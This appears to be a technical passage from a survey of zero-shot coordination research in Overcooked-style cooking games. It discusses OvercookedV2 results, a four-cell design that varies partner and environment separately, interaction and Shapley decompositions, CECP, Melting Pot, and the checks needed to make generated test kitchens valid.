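Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that covering more states would not be enough. In their experiments, each cook sees only two cells in every direction and starts in a random position. An indicator shows which of two possible recipes is currently required, and in the new layouts only one cook can get close enough to read it. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a cook who alternates between the recipes without knowing which is required earns zero points on average.

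They built three types of layout, each in a simple and a larger version:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can pay a small penalty to press a button that displays the recipe to the other cook. The communication is "grounded" because the display is true whatever the two players have agreed.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether a delivery was correct. The informed cook might put an onion on a counter to request onion soup. If the delivery succeeds, both can keep using the signal, and if it fails, they can try another meaning.
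- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. One cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the other puts in the pot.

Gessler and colleagues compared plain self-play and state augmentation with FCP and other-play. Other-play randomly swaps the two ingredients in what each agent sees during training, to discourage conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. The first column of scores is for state-augmented agents paired with their own copies, and the other columns give cross-play scores.

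| Layout | Augmented, self-play | Plain self-play agents, cross-play | Augmented, cross-play | Other-play, cross-play | FCP, cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 156 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 165 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 161 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 137 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 170 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
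| Demo Cook Wide | 192 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

A negative score means a pair delivered more wrong soups than right ones. Recordings show that the plain self-play agents adopted private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. They stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup when paired with a stranger. FCP did best in the first four layouts but never scored above 46, and its agents also scored poorly with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues expect off-belief learning, the method behind Fukushima and Puphal's literal-minded Hanabi agents, to discover the button, but left that test for future work.

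Demo Cook Simple is an exception. State augmentation tripled the cross-play score there, so unfamiliar states apparently caused much of the loss. This is plausible because onions in a pot indicate onion soup without any prior agreement. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also tests on Demo Cook Simple and, for a related reason, centres each agent's view on the agent to reduce dependence on fixed kitchen coordinates.

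In the other layouts, the failure of state augmentation suggests that conventions caused the loss but doesn't prove that they caused all of it. The agents in OvercookedV2 need a memory to remember recipes that are out of sight. A new partner produces unfamiliar sequences of events as well as unfamiliar states, and an agent that starts an episode from a saved state gets no practice with the sequence that led to it. The same concern applies to other agents with a memory tested on OvercookedV2, including the sequence models that Jing and colleagues evaluate.

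### A probe with recorded states

A tester can look for this problem in a finished agent without retraining it. The agent plays in the states that strangers produce, but with its own copy as the partner:

1. Record games between other pairs in the ego agent's training kitchen. Every ten timesteps, save the complete state, including the cooks' positions, what they hold, every object on a counter and the pot timers.
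2. Start the ego agent and its copy from a sample of these states and let them play a full-length game from each.
3. Repeat this with states saved from the ego agent's own self-play games, as a control.
4. Compare the results with the ordinary self-play score and the score with the new partner.

The control is needed because a game that begins halfway through differs from a normal game in harmless ways. For example, a pot may already contain a soup, and an agent with memory starts with no record of earlier events. If the agent scores about as well from its own saved states as from the normal start, these differences don't matter much.

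Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent paired with its copy scores 200 from both the normal start and its own saved states, but 120 from other pairs' states. With a new partner, it scores 80 from the normal start. The score falls by 120 points (200 − 80) with the new partner and by 80 points (200 − 120) from the other pairs' states, so the tester can reproduce two-thirds of the loss without a new partner. Training the agent from a wider range of states would be a sensible first remedy.

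The probe can understate or overstate the effect of unfamiliar states, so the split of 80 points lost to unfamiliar states and 40 to conventions is not exact. It can understate the effect because it disturbs the game only once, at the start, and the agent and its copy may soon return to a familiar routine, while a real partner keeps creating new states until the game ends. It can overstate the effect because the agent and its copy are equally unprepared for the recorded states, while a real partner might know what to do and help the agent recover. The agent could even score 60 in the probe and 80 with the new partner. This would attribute 140 points of a 120-point loss to the recorded states, which is impossible in a true decomposition.

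Recorded games between other pairs may contain states that the ego agent and its new partner would never reach together. The tester can record that pair's own games instead, but some states in those games will already reflect the ego agent's mistakes.

Testers can also misread the probe if the agent has learned to recognise strangers. Sarkar and colleagues found that when training rewards an agent for doing badly with other agents, it may learn a "handshake". In their illustration, a cook puts a plate in an odd place and sabotages the game if the partner doesn't pick it up. In the probe, such an agent might find the plate untouched and sabotage its own copy. The tester would then blame unfamiliar states, when the agent had actually mistaken its copy for a stranger.

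Sarkar and colleagues discourage handshakes with a training method that works much like the probe. In "mixed-play", an episode begins with a random mixture of self-play and cross-play actions, then switches without warning to pure self-play, and the agent earns its normal reward from then on. In a small balancing game, agents trained without mixed-play deliberately stepped off the beam in 16 percent of cross-play games, while agents trained with it never did. Ordinary self-play gives an agent no reason to sabotage strangers, so the complication mainly concerns agents trained to be incompatible with others.

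The 40 points that the probe didn't reproduce may also reflect a slow partner rather than conventions. Training a "gold standard" agent directly with the new partner, as Carroll and colleagues did, gives an estimate of that effect. If that pair also scores only about 80, the ego agent is already doing roughly as well as any agent could with that partner, and the weakness that lost it 80 points in the probe had little effect on its score in this pairing.

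## Varying partner and environment independently

When two changes might each explain a result, experimenters normally test every combination of them. For a coordination benchmark, this means pairing the ego agent with a familiar partner p and a new partner q, and running both pairs in a familiar environment m and a new environment m′. This crossed design has four cells, each with its own score. Here they are with invented results for one agent:

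| | Familiar environment m | New environment m′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar partner p | S(ego, p; m) = 200 | S(ego, p; m′) = 100 |
| New partner q | S(ego, q; m) = 140 | S(ego, q; m′) = 20 |

In practice, p, q, m and m′ usually stand for sets of partners and layouts, and each score is an average over them. The same new partners must play in both environments. If a tester recruits one group of people for the old kitchen and a more skilled group for the new one, both groups count as new, but the partners have changed along with the kitchen.

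### What each cell is for

An agent that scores 200 with its training partner in its training kitchen has learned the task. Without that baseline, an agent that scores 20 with a new partner in a new kitchen may have generalised badly, or it may have scored 20 in training too.

The usual zero-shot protocol reports scores like the 140. Without that score, a tester can't tell whether the agent has trouble with unfamiliar partners in general or only in a kitchen it doesn't know.

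The score of 100 measures how well the agent does the job in a new kitchen with a partner whose habits it knows. Jing and colleagues' benchmark lacks this cell. A tester could not tell from the other three scores whether the new kitchen causes trouble even with a familiar partner. If the missing score were 200, the new kitchen would do harm only with a stranger. If it were 20, the agent would do as badly there with its usual partner as with a stranger, and its trouble with the kitchen would need fixing first.

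The agent scores 20 under joint shift, the condition a household robot faces on its first day in a customer's home. A tester who skips this cell has to estimate its score from the others. Subtracting the separate losses gives 200 − 60 − 100 = 40, twice the agent's actual score.

The scores of 200 and 20 alone can't separate the effect of changing the partner from the effect of changing the environment. The cooking agent's drop from 160 points to 0 has the same problem. Statisticians call such effects "aliased". Playing more games in the same two cells makes both scores more precise but doesn't separate the effects.

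### Partner effect, environment effect and interaction

The partner effect is the change in score when a new partner replaces a familiar one and the environment stays the same. It has a separate value for each environment:

- in m: S(ego, q; m) − S(ego, p; m) = 140 − 200 = −60
- in m′: S(ego, q; m′) − S(ego, p; m′) = 20 − 100 = −80

The environment effect is the change in score when the environment is new and the partner stays the same:

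- with p: S(ego, p; m′) − S(ego, p; m) = 100 − 200 = −100
- with q: S(ego, q; m′) − S(ego, q; m) = 20 − 140 = −120

The interaction measures how much the partner effect depends on the environment:

I = [S(ego, q; m′) − S(ego, p; m′)] − [S(ego, q; m) − S(ego, p; m)] = −80 − (−60) = −20

Subtracting one environment effect from the other gives the same answer, since −120 − (−100) is also −20. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* uses this formula for medical trials in which patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. A result of zero means the two effects add up. In the cooking example, partnering with a stranger lowers the score by 20 points more in the new kitchen than in the old one.

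The formula doesn't identify the cause of the extra loss. The agent may struggle to learn the stranger's habits while also finding its way around the new kitchen. Or the stranger may play worse there, in which case the extra loss has little to do with the agent.

A positive interaction needs even more care, because scores in the original Overcooked can't fall below zero. Suppose another agent scores 200 with a familiar partner in a familiar kitchen, 140 with a new partner in that kitchen, and 0 in a new kitchen with either partner. Its interaction is (0 − 0) − (140 − 200) = +60. The agent already scores zero in the new kitchen with its familiar partner, so a new partner can't lower the score further, and the +60 is not evidence that the agent handles new partners better in new kitchens.

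### Dividing the loss between the two causes

The agent in the example loses 180 points when both things change. A developer will want to know how much of this is due to the partner, and the answer depends on the order in which the changes happen:

| Order | Loss from the partner | Loss from the environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner first | 200 − 140 = 60 | 140 − 20 = 120 |
| Environment first | 100 − 20 = 80 | 200 − 100 = 100 |
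| Average | 70 | 110 |

Both orders account for all 180 points, and neither is more correct. A standard solution is to average them. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses a more general form of this method to explain why a prediction model performs differently when its data changes in several ways at once. Each cause is assigned its average contribution over every possible order, which cooperative game theory calls the Shapley value. These values always add up to the total change, and a cause that makes no difference in any order receives zero.

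With only two causes, the averages are also the statistical main effects. The calculation splits the interaction of 20 equally, so the partner's share is 60 + 10 = 70 and the environment's is 100 + 10 = 110.

However, the averages can hide the most useful information. Here are two more invented agents:

| | Both familiar | New partner only | New environment only | Both new | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
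| Agent A | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | −200 |
| Agent B | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +200 |

For both agents, the averages attribute 100 points to the partner and 100 to the environment. But Agent A copes with either change alone, so giving it a familiar partner in the new kitchen restores the full 200 points. A familiar partner doesn't raise Agent B's score there, because Agent B can't play in the new kitchen with anyone. A developer could therefore fix Agent A with whichever of the two remedies is easier, but would need both for Agent B.

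The averages also don't predict the loss in any particular situation. In the original example, the partner's share is 70 points, but a stranger lowers the agent's score by 60 points in the old kitchen and 80 in the new one. For a robot that will stay in one home and meet many visitors, the relevant figure is 60.

### Differences and ratios

A tester could also express these effects as ratios instead of differences in points. In the familiar kitchen, the new partner lowers the score from 200 to 140, which is 70 percent of the original. If a new partner lowered the score by the same proportion in every kitchen, the score under joint shift would be 70 percent of 100, or 70 points. The agent scores only 20, which is 50 points below this prediction but 20 points below the 40 predicted by adding the losses.

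The clinical trials paper includes the corresponding formula, which for this example gives (20 × 200) / (140 × 100) ≈ 0.29. A value of 1 would mean no interaction on the ratio scale.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the choice of scale. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The increase is 5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the additive scale. But the outcome doubles in the first group and rises by a third in the second, so there is an interaction on the multiplicative scale.

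The direction of the interaction can also depend on which prediction is used. If the agent in the cooking example had scored 50 under joint shift, its score would have been above the additive prediction of 40 but below the ratio prediction of 70. Two testers could both calculate correctly, yet one could report that the two changes do less harm together than expected and the other that they do more.

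Whether to compare scores by ratio or by difference depends on the game. If a partner stands idle for 30 percent of the time, the pair may lose roughly the same proportion of its soups in any kitchen, which suggests a ratio. If the partner spoils one delivery per game, a difference in points makes more sense. A ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero, and it means little when scores are negative, as many were in OvercookedV2. Publishing all four scores lets readers try both.

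Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, which deals with genes whose effects depend on a person's environment, gives the example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another.

The same could easily happen in Overcooked. Suppose an agent scores 200 with its own copy and 140 with a person in the training kitchen. In a new kitchen, the agent and its copy score 0, but a person can cook there alone and earns 60 points for the team. The partner effect goes from −60 to +60, so an unfamiliar partner appears to help in the new kitchen even though the agent contributes nothing there.

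### A test with all four cells

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* contains the clearest published example of a four-cell test. Zhang and colleagues ran it to evaluate Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), a training method intended to prepare agents for joint shift.

CECP builds on CEC and has two stages:

1. Several agents train separately by CEC. The researchers save versions of each from early, middle and late in training, so that the collection includes both weak and strong players.
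2. These agents stop learning and become the partners of a new agent, the "cooperator", which trains with them across generated environments.

While FCP averages the score over many partners in a single environment, and CEC averages the self-play score over many environments, CECP averages over both partners and environments:

J = E[ S(ego, partner; m) ], over random partners and random environments

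Each cooperator trained with six partners and earlier versions of those partners, while two more agents were reserved for testing. Every agent trained for 3 billion steps, so a cooperator and its six partners used 21 billion steps in total, compared with 3 billion for a single CEC agent.

Varying everything at once makes learning harder. Jha and colleagues had already tried adding random partner actions to CEC, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the cooperator the additional task of predicting the next state of the game. A recurrent network condenses the game so far into a list of numbers, and a second network uses these numbers and the cooperator's own action to predict the state of the kitchen one step later. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, the correct prediction shows one more onion there. To get this right, the network has to predict the partner's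 action as well as learn how pots work. Removing this task clearly lowered cross-play scores in Overcooked.

The four-cell test used the foraging game described earlier, in which both players have to stand on the same goal. New environments had goal positions that no agent had met in training. Zhang and colleagues compared CECP with self-play, FCP and CEC:

- With a familiar partner and familiar goal positions, all four methods did well.
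- When the goals moved to new positions, self-play and FCP failed, while CEC still did well.
- With a new partner, CEC's score dropped.
- With a new partner and new goal positions, CEC earned about half as much as CECP, the only method that coped with both changes.

A test with only the two extreme cells would have shown self-play and CEC both losing reward under joint shift, but the other two cells show that they lost it for different reasons. Self-play failed as soon as the goals moved, even with a familiar partner, whereas CEC handled the new positions but had trouble with new partners. The obvious next step is to train self-play with more goal positions and CEC with more partners. CECP's results fit the diagnosis for CEC, although its prediction task and longer training may also have helped.

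"About half" compares two agents, CEC and CECP, in the same cell, so it is not an interaction in the sense defined above. Calculating CEC's interaction requires comparing how much it loses with new partners at familiar goal positions and how much it loses with them at new positions. If the two losses are equal, the interaction is zero, however far CEC falls behind CECP.

### Who counts as familiar

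"Familiar" may mean different things for different methods, and Zhang and colleagues don't define it separately for each one. The natural reading is a partner from training, which for self-play and CEC is the agent's own copy. FCP and CECP agents train with a population of other agents and never play with their own copies.

When the goals move in a new environment, a self-play agent's copy has as much trouble finding them as the agent does, so the environment effect for self-play measures the failure of both players. CECP's training partners are CEC agents, which can find the goals in new positions. When each agent plays with a familiar partner, part of CECP's advantage over self-play may therefore come from having a more capable teammate, especially since neither player can score alone in this game.

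A related problem affects another comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who paired agents at new goal positions both with copies of themselves and with separately trained agents of the same type. The difference between the two pairings was smaller for CECP than for CEC. For CEC, this difference measures the effect of changing partners, because a CEC agent trains with its copy. A CECP agent has trained with neither partner. It still shares habits with its copy, so a large difference would have suggested private conventions, but the small difference doesn't show how much worse CECP does with new partners than with its training partners.

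*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) warns against a similar confusion. It presents a grid of scores for several types of agent paired with several types of partner. With one exception, which the paper points out, every partner in the grid is new to every agent. The partners on the diagonal, where the types match, could be mistaken for the agent's training partners, but they are different individuals produced by the same training procedure.

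Agents from two population methods, one of them FCP, depended on the procedure that had produced their partners, while agents trained with deliberately slow and inconsistent partners did not. A "new" partner can therefore be a new individual from a known procedure or a partner from a different procedure, and the second is probably harder for many agents. A tester can choose either for q but should say which, and p should be a partner that the agent trained with.

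The meaning of "familiar environment" also depends on how the agent was trained. For an agent trained in a single kitchen, it means that kitchen. A CEC agent may never see the same kitchen twice, so for that agent it can only mean a layout of the kind the generator produces. Its score in the familiar cell therefore already involves some generalisation, which makes its losses in the other cells look smaller than those of an agent that knows one kitchen perfectly.

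### CECP in Overcooked

Zhang and colleagues also tested CECP in Overcooked, but these tests don't fill all four cells. The comparison included self-play, FCP and three other methods that train in a single layout. MEP (maximum entropy population) rewards variety within the partner population. CoMeDi, the method by Sarkar and colleagues that uses mixed-play, trains partners with different conventions. PACE rewards an agent for identifying its partner. The same test puts different methods in different cells:

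| Test | Methods trained in one layout | CEC and CECP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-play in the five standard kitchens | new partner, familiar environment | both new |
| Imitations of human players in the five standard kitchens | new partner, familiar environment | both new |
| People in two standard kitchens | new partner, familiar environment | both new |
| Cross-play in 100 generated kitchens | both new | both new |

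No test used a familiar partner, so the partner effect is unknown for every method. The single-layout methods showed a severe environment effect with new partners, since all of them failed in the generated kitchens. For CECP, both the partner and the kitchen were new in every test, so any difference between its scores in the standard and generated kitchens would only mean that one set of kitchens is harder than the other.

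CECP had the highest average score in all four tests. In three of them, the single-layout agents it was compared with played in kitchens they had trained in, which makes CECP's ranking more impressive but the size of its lead hard to interpret. The lead would have been larger if FCP had also faced new kitchens, and might have been larger if CECP had trained in the standard kitchens.

Cross-play may overstate CECP's performance for another reason. If several cooperators trained with the same six partners, they could all have adapted to the same habits, which would help them when paired with each other. The tests with people don't have this weakness, nor do the tests with the imitations, which the researchers built from recordings of human play used only for evaluation.

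For the human study, the researchers recruited 73 people online and assigned each to either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. After a tutorial, each person played one 200-timestep game with an agent from each of six methods (all of those above except self-play), in random order. The program picked each agent from eight trained with that method, so that the results would not depend on a single training run.

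Across the two kitchens, people earned significantly more with CECP than with any other method tested. They also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less. The comparison did not include E3T, which earned more than either version of CEC in human trials by Jha and colleagues, so it is still unknown whether CECP would beat the strongest known rival.

### Evidence that CECP adapts to its partner

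A small partner effect could mean that an agent adapts to each partner, or that it follows one safe routine that suits most of them. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of adaptation inside the CECP agents. They could predict from the network's activations whether a partner came from early, middle or late in its training. Accuracy was above chance and improved as the game went on. The same analysis of a CEC agent showed no such improvement.

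The method also worked to some extent with people. Participants the analysis classed as "late" (skilled) reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. The network also predicted people's movements better than chance, and did so more accurately in higher-scoring games.

An agent might detect a partner's skill without acting on it, so the researchers also checked what CECP agents did in identical states with partners of different skill. In one Coordination Ring state, the upper pot contains two onions, the right-hand pot contains one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the right-hand pot, which is closer. With a weak partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and add the third onion, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

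A broader analysis supports the same conclusion, which matters because examples like this are easy to select after the fact. Zhang and colleagues collected 8,000 games for each level of partner skill and kept only the states that the agent had visited more than ten times at every level. In all five standard kitchens, the agents' choices depended on the partner's skill more than they would by chance (p < 0.001), which is good evidence that the agents adapt to skill. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network captures a partner's general ability rather than specific intentions, so it may be less useful with a skilled partner who follows an unusual convention.

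Some of the training partners' conventions did conflict. In another Coordination Ring state, some partners carry an onion clockwise around the loop and others carry it counterclockwise, which is a clearer conflict than the choice beside the pot in Counter Circuit.

Overall, though, CECP's partners weren't unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the agents in each population acted in the same states, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all agents act alike. Averaged over the five kitchens, it was 0.299 for CECP's partners, 0.309 for FCP's, 0.336 for MEP's and 0.429 for CoMeDi's. This kind of variety doesn't explain why CECP did better than the other population methods. But the measure counts harmless differences as well as conflicting ones, so an agent could train with a high-scoring population without learning much about coordination.

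### Melting Pot keeps the setting fixed

Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent tests from DeepMind, deliberately measures only generalization to new partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) summarize its structure as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". The substrate is the physical part of the game, including the map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of other agents that the researchers trained in advance and reserved for testing.

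Developers may train their agents on the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the background population. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) explains that the benchmark assumes agents already know the substrate because it aims to isolate generalisation to new social situations. The paper contrasts this with most research on generalisation in reinforcement learning, which changes the physical setting. The updated version has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 test scenarios, covering cooperation, competition and mixed motives.

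Many of the games have more than two players, so Melting Pot can also vary the proportion of unfamiliar players. The tested agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios, where they may have to follow conventions they did not help form. The score is the average reward of the tested agents alone. This makes no difference in an Overcooked-style game, where all players share the reward, but in a competitive game it prevents the unfamiliar players' rewards from raising the score.

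Leibo and colleagues also include a "universalization" mode, in which copies of a single policy fill every position. For an agent trained by self-play, this is close to the cell where both partner and environment are familiar. A tester can use this mode and the ordinary scenarios to calculate the partner effect in m. The physical setting can't cause the drop because it hasn't changed, but unfamiliar states can. Leibo and colleagues note that an agent should do well only if its training has explored behaviour similar to the background population's.

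The cells with a new environment are missing by design. Leibo and colleagues point out that a policy generally can't transfer between substrates, because the observations and available actions may differ. A policy for capture the flag has no sensible way to play a cooking game, so its score there would be meaningless.

The cooking substrates might be an exception. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes seven kitchens, five of them named after the standard Overcooked layouts, and a policy trained in one might be able to run in another if they share the same observations and actions. But each background population belongs to a single substrate, so the strangers in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring are different agents. To fill all four cells and compare the partner effect in the two kitchens, a tester would need to find one set of strangers that can cook in both.

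## Choosing the test environments

The new environments in a crossed design must meet three requirements. Each must be new to the agent in a way the tester can state. Two players must be able to finish the task there in the time available. The best way to play must also still depend on the partner, because otherwise pairing the agent with a new partner doesn't test whether it cooperates well.

### Degrees of novelty

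A test kitchen can differ from the training kitchen in small or large ways. These are six common changes, roughly from smallest to largest:

| Change | What the agent has to do differently |
| --- | --- |
| Starting positions | join its usual routine from another cell |
| Object positions | find new routes between onions, pots, dishes and serving point |
| Rotation | do the same work with left and right exchanged for up and down |
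| Wall structure | find new paths and new places to pass things |
| Size | plan longer trips, often with the partner further away |
| Recipe | use other ingredients, and work out which dish the partner is making |

The order is only approximate. In Forced Coordination, a cook who starts on the other side of the barrier has a different job, so a new starting position can be harder than a new set of walls. A rotation changes everything the agent sees but keeps all the distances the same, so the best possible score doesn't change. Jha and colleagues included rotations in CEC training because an agent that can cook in a wide kitchen should also be able to cook in the same kitchen when it is rotated.

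It helps to make one kind of change at a time. If an agent copes with moved objects but fails when the walls move too, the tester knows roughly how much change it can handle. A new recipe is best left until last because it changes the game's rules or rewards as well as its starting state.

A test environment's novelty also depends on what the agent trained on. A kitchen with the same walls as Cramped Room but rearranged objects is a small change for an agent trained on Cramped Room and a large one for an agent trained on Counter Circuit.

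### How the CEC generator builds a kitchen

The generator behind the 100 test kitchens described earlier shows how much can hide behind the word "new". According to Jha and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Pick one of the five standard layouts at random and remove the objects and cooks, leaving walls and floor.
2. Place one dish pile, one onion pile, one pot and one serving point on wall cells that a cook can reach.
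3. Place a second object of each kind on the remaining free wall cells. (The written description allows any free wall cell, while the pseudocode allows only reachable ones.)
4. Place the two cooks on random floor cells. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, put one cook in each half.
5. With probability one half, rotate the grid 90 degrees clockwise.
6. Fill the space around the kitchen with wall until the grid measures 9×9.
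7. Compare the result with a list of held-out levels, and start again if it matches one.

The written description and the pseudocode also differ on what counts as a match. In the description, a kitchen matches a held-out level if its serving points, pots, dish piles and onion piles are in the same positions. The pseudocode compares the whole grid. If the grid includes the cooks, a copy of a held-out kitchen could fail to count as a match because one cook starts a single cell away.

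Either way, the comparison catches only exact matches. A generated kitchen could match the original Cramped Room except for a second pot and still pass. A held-out level rotated by 90 degrees could also pass, unless the list includes the rotated version.

The check is needed even though the number of possible layouts is huge. In Cramped Room, a cook can reach only ten wall cells. The pseudocode places two objects of each of the four kinds on these cells and leaves two bare, which gives 10! / (2!)⁵ = 113,400 arrangements, or 226,800 with rotation. If training episodes last the usual 400 timesteps, 3 billion steps amount to 7.5 million episodes, about 1.5 million of them with Cramped Room's walls. The agent would therefore train on each arrangement six or seven times on average, though usually with different starting positions. In a kitchen this small, a tester can't rely on chance to keep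 test layouts out of training and needs to put them all on the held-out list.

A bigger limitation is that CEC agents trained with the same five wall layouts that appear in the test kitchens. Their success supports the claim that they can handle new arrangements of objects and cooks within familiar walls, but it doesn't show that they could cook in a kitchen with an unfamiliar wall layout.

The same 100 kitchens were a harder test for the single-layout agents, because about four in five had walls from a layout those agents had never trained in. Unfamiliar walls alone don't explain their scores, since they also scored zero in the kitchens with familiar walls. But a comparison of how well two methods handle new environments should use environments that are equally new to both.

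### Other ways to hold out a layout

One alternative is to train an agent on four of the standard layouts and test it on the fifth. The test layout is then new to the agent, and other researchers already know it well. Repeating this for each layout takes five training runs and produces only five test layouts, which vary widely in difficulty. Four training layouts are also few enough for an agent to memorise, so a failure on the fifth may reflect the lack of variety in training more than a weakness in the method.

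A tester could combine this with the CEC generator by training on kitchens built from four of the wall plans and testing on many kitchens built from the fifth. This would test how well agents handle new walls without relying on a single map. It would still require five training runs, one for each held-out plan, each perhaps as long as the original 3 billion steps.

Mirrored layouts are another option. Flipping a kitchen from left to right preserves every distance and every possible division of work, so a lower score can't be due to a harder kitchen. But the change is mild, and an agent that handles it may still fail when the walls are in different places.

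### Whether two players can finish

Jha and colleagues say their kitchens are solvable because the generator places at least one object of each kind within a cook's reach. They contrast this with *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, whose generation method can produce unsolvable levels.

A basic reachability check begins at a cook's starting cell and marks every floor cell the cook can walk to, then every object or counter next to those cells. Having one object of each kind within reach is enough to make soup eventually in an undivided kitchen, but it may not be in a divided one, where the cooks also need somewhere to pass things across.

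A generated kitchen can be unsolvable even if every object is within reach of at least one cook. In Forced Coordination, the barrier between the cooks consists of three counters that both can reach. The generator could put both serving points and a dish pile on those counters, both onion piles in the left half, and both pots and the other dish pile in the right half. The left cook would then have no free counter on which to pass an onion to the right cook, so they could never make soup. Such kitchens should be rare, but none of the steps that Jha and colleagues describe would exclude them. A better check would also require a free shared counter or a shared pot wherever an ingredient has to cross from one cook to the other.

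Even when the task is possible, the players may run out of time. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* includes measurements from Burrito, another cooking game. A program that plans the shortest route for a single player needs 137 steps to complete the recipe in the Open layout, 156 in Ring and 172 in Hallway. The episodes last 2,400 steps, which is plenty of time. If episodes lasted only 150 steps, a lone player could finish in Open but not in Ring or Hallway, even though all the objects would still be within reach.

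A kitchen where even the best pair barely has time to serve a soup is also a poor test. If that pair needs 150 steps per soup, it can serve two soups in a 400-step game but only one in a 200-step game, the length Jha and colleagues used with human players. The score in the shorter game is then either 0 or 20, which is too coarse to distinguish a good partner from a mediocre one.

Even a minority of impossible kitchens can distort a crossed design. Consider a hypothetical agent that scores 200 with a familiar partner and 140 with a new one, both in its training kitchen and in every solvable new kitchen. If 20 of the 100 new kitchens are impossible and it scores 0 in them, its averages across the new kitchens fall to 160 and 112. The new environments appear to lower its score with a familiar partner by 40 points, although it plays equally well wherever soup is possible. The partner effect in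 the new kitchens appears to be 112 − 160 = −48 instead of −60, so the interaction is −48 − (−60) = +12 when it should be zero.

Testers should therefore remove impossible kitchens before they test any agent. To find them, they can run a planner that controls both cooks, or train a pair of agents in each kitchen and check the pair's score. They shouldn't use the results of the agents under test to choose the kitchens, since this would favour kitchens that suit those agents.

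### Whether the partner still matters

Before CEC existed, *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination* (Fontaine et al., 2021) studied how to generate kitchen layouts that change how a team works. Jha and colleagues cite it among several studies of generated environments, and note that these studies typically test agents with the same team as in training. In a crossed design, such tests cover the combination of a familiar partner and a new environment, which coordination benchmarks often leave out.

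A layout can hide poor cooperation if one player can do nearly all the work. Suppose the best pair scores 200 in a kitchen, and the best single cook, with a partner who never moves, scores 180. An agent that ignores its partner can then lose only about 20 points, provided the partner stays out of its way. If the single cook scores 100, the same agent could lose as much as 100. A tester can measure how much one player can score alone in each layout by running a capable agent with a motionless partner.

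The measurement should cover the training kitchen too. If cooking alone is much easier in the new kitchens than in the old one, new partners will appear to hurt performance less there, even if the agent cooperates no better. The original layout's name doesn't reliably indicate whether one cook can make soup alone. The CEC generator can put a complete set of objects on one side of Forced Coordination's barrier, so that one cook can, or split the objects in Asymmetric Advantages so that neither can.

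Requiring two cooks isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues compared seven training methods in the standard layouts and found that Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages did not distinguish between them. Even plain self-play did well in both. They suggest that these layouts require too few cooperative strategies. In Forced Coordination, for example, a cook with the onions has little to do except pass them on, whoever the partner is.

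They then tried two layouts that require more frequent interaction. In one, the cooks have to pass ingredients in both directions, and in the other they have to share a corridor and a limited number of spare counters. The differences between training methods were larger in both.

What matters for the test is whether different partners call for different behaviour. Let BR(p) be the best response to partner p in kitchen m′, and BR(q) the best response to partner q. The cost of treating q as if they were p is:

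C = S(BR(q), q; m′) − S(BR(p), q; m′)

Suppose partner p is fast at preparing onions and slow at serving, while q is the reverse. The best response to p concentrates on serving, and the best response to q concentrates on preparing onions. With q, the agent trained for q might score 200 and the agent trained for p only 120, so using the wrong agent loses 80 points. In a kitchen where this loss is close to zero for every pair of partners, an agent gains nothing by telling them apart. A slow partner may still lower the score there, but the agent can't do anything about it.

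Measuring this loss takes extra training because each partner needs its own best response in each kitchen layout, but a tester could measure it on a sample of layouts. Wang and colleagues' toolkit already trains a best response to each test partner, so the only additional step is to pair each best response with the other partners.

### Agents learn about partners when it pays

An Overcooked kitchen where the partner hardly matters is also a poor place for agents to learn about partners. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with memory in Overcooked, with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. Each partner had a separate delay between actions for each job, drawn from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 timesteps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 in testing. The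 agents received a reward for soup but none for predicting or identifying their partner.

In the main condition, the agent had an extra action that set which job its partner did, which made it useful to identify the job the partner was better at. A second group of agents trained with the same range of partners but could not direct them, and a third group trained with only one partner.

The researchers then paired the agents with 46 partners in each of five layouts and used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speed from the agent's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of a game but became more accurate as it went on, most of all for the agents that could direct a varied set of partners. Accuracy was much lower for the agents that could not direct them, and lower even than for the agents trained with one partner.

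The title's "only when it matters" slightly overstates the result, since the probes also improved for the agents that had no control. The agents being compared also differed in more than their incentive. An agent's memory may include the orders it has given, and if it usually assigns each partner the job that partner does faster, a probe could predict the partners' speed from the orders alone.

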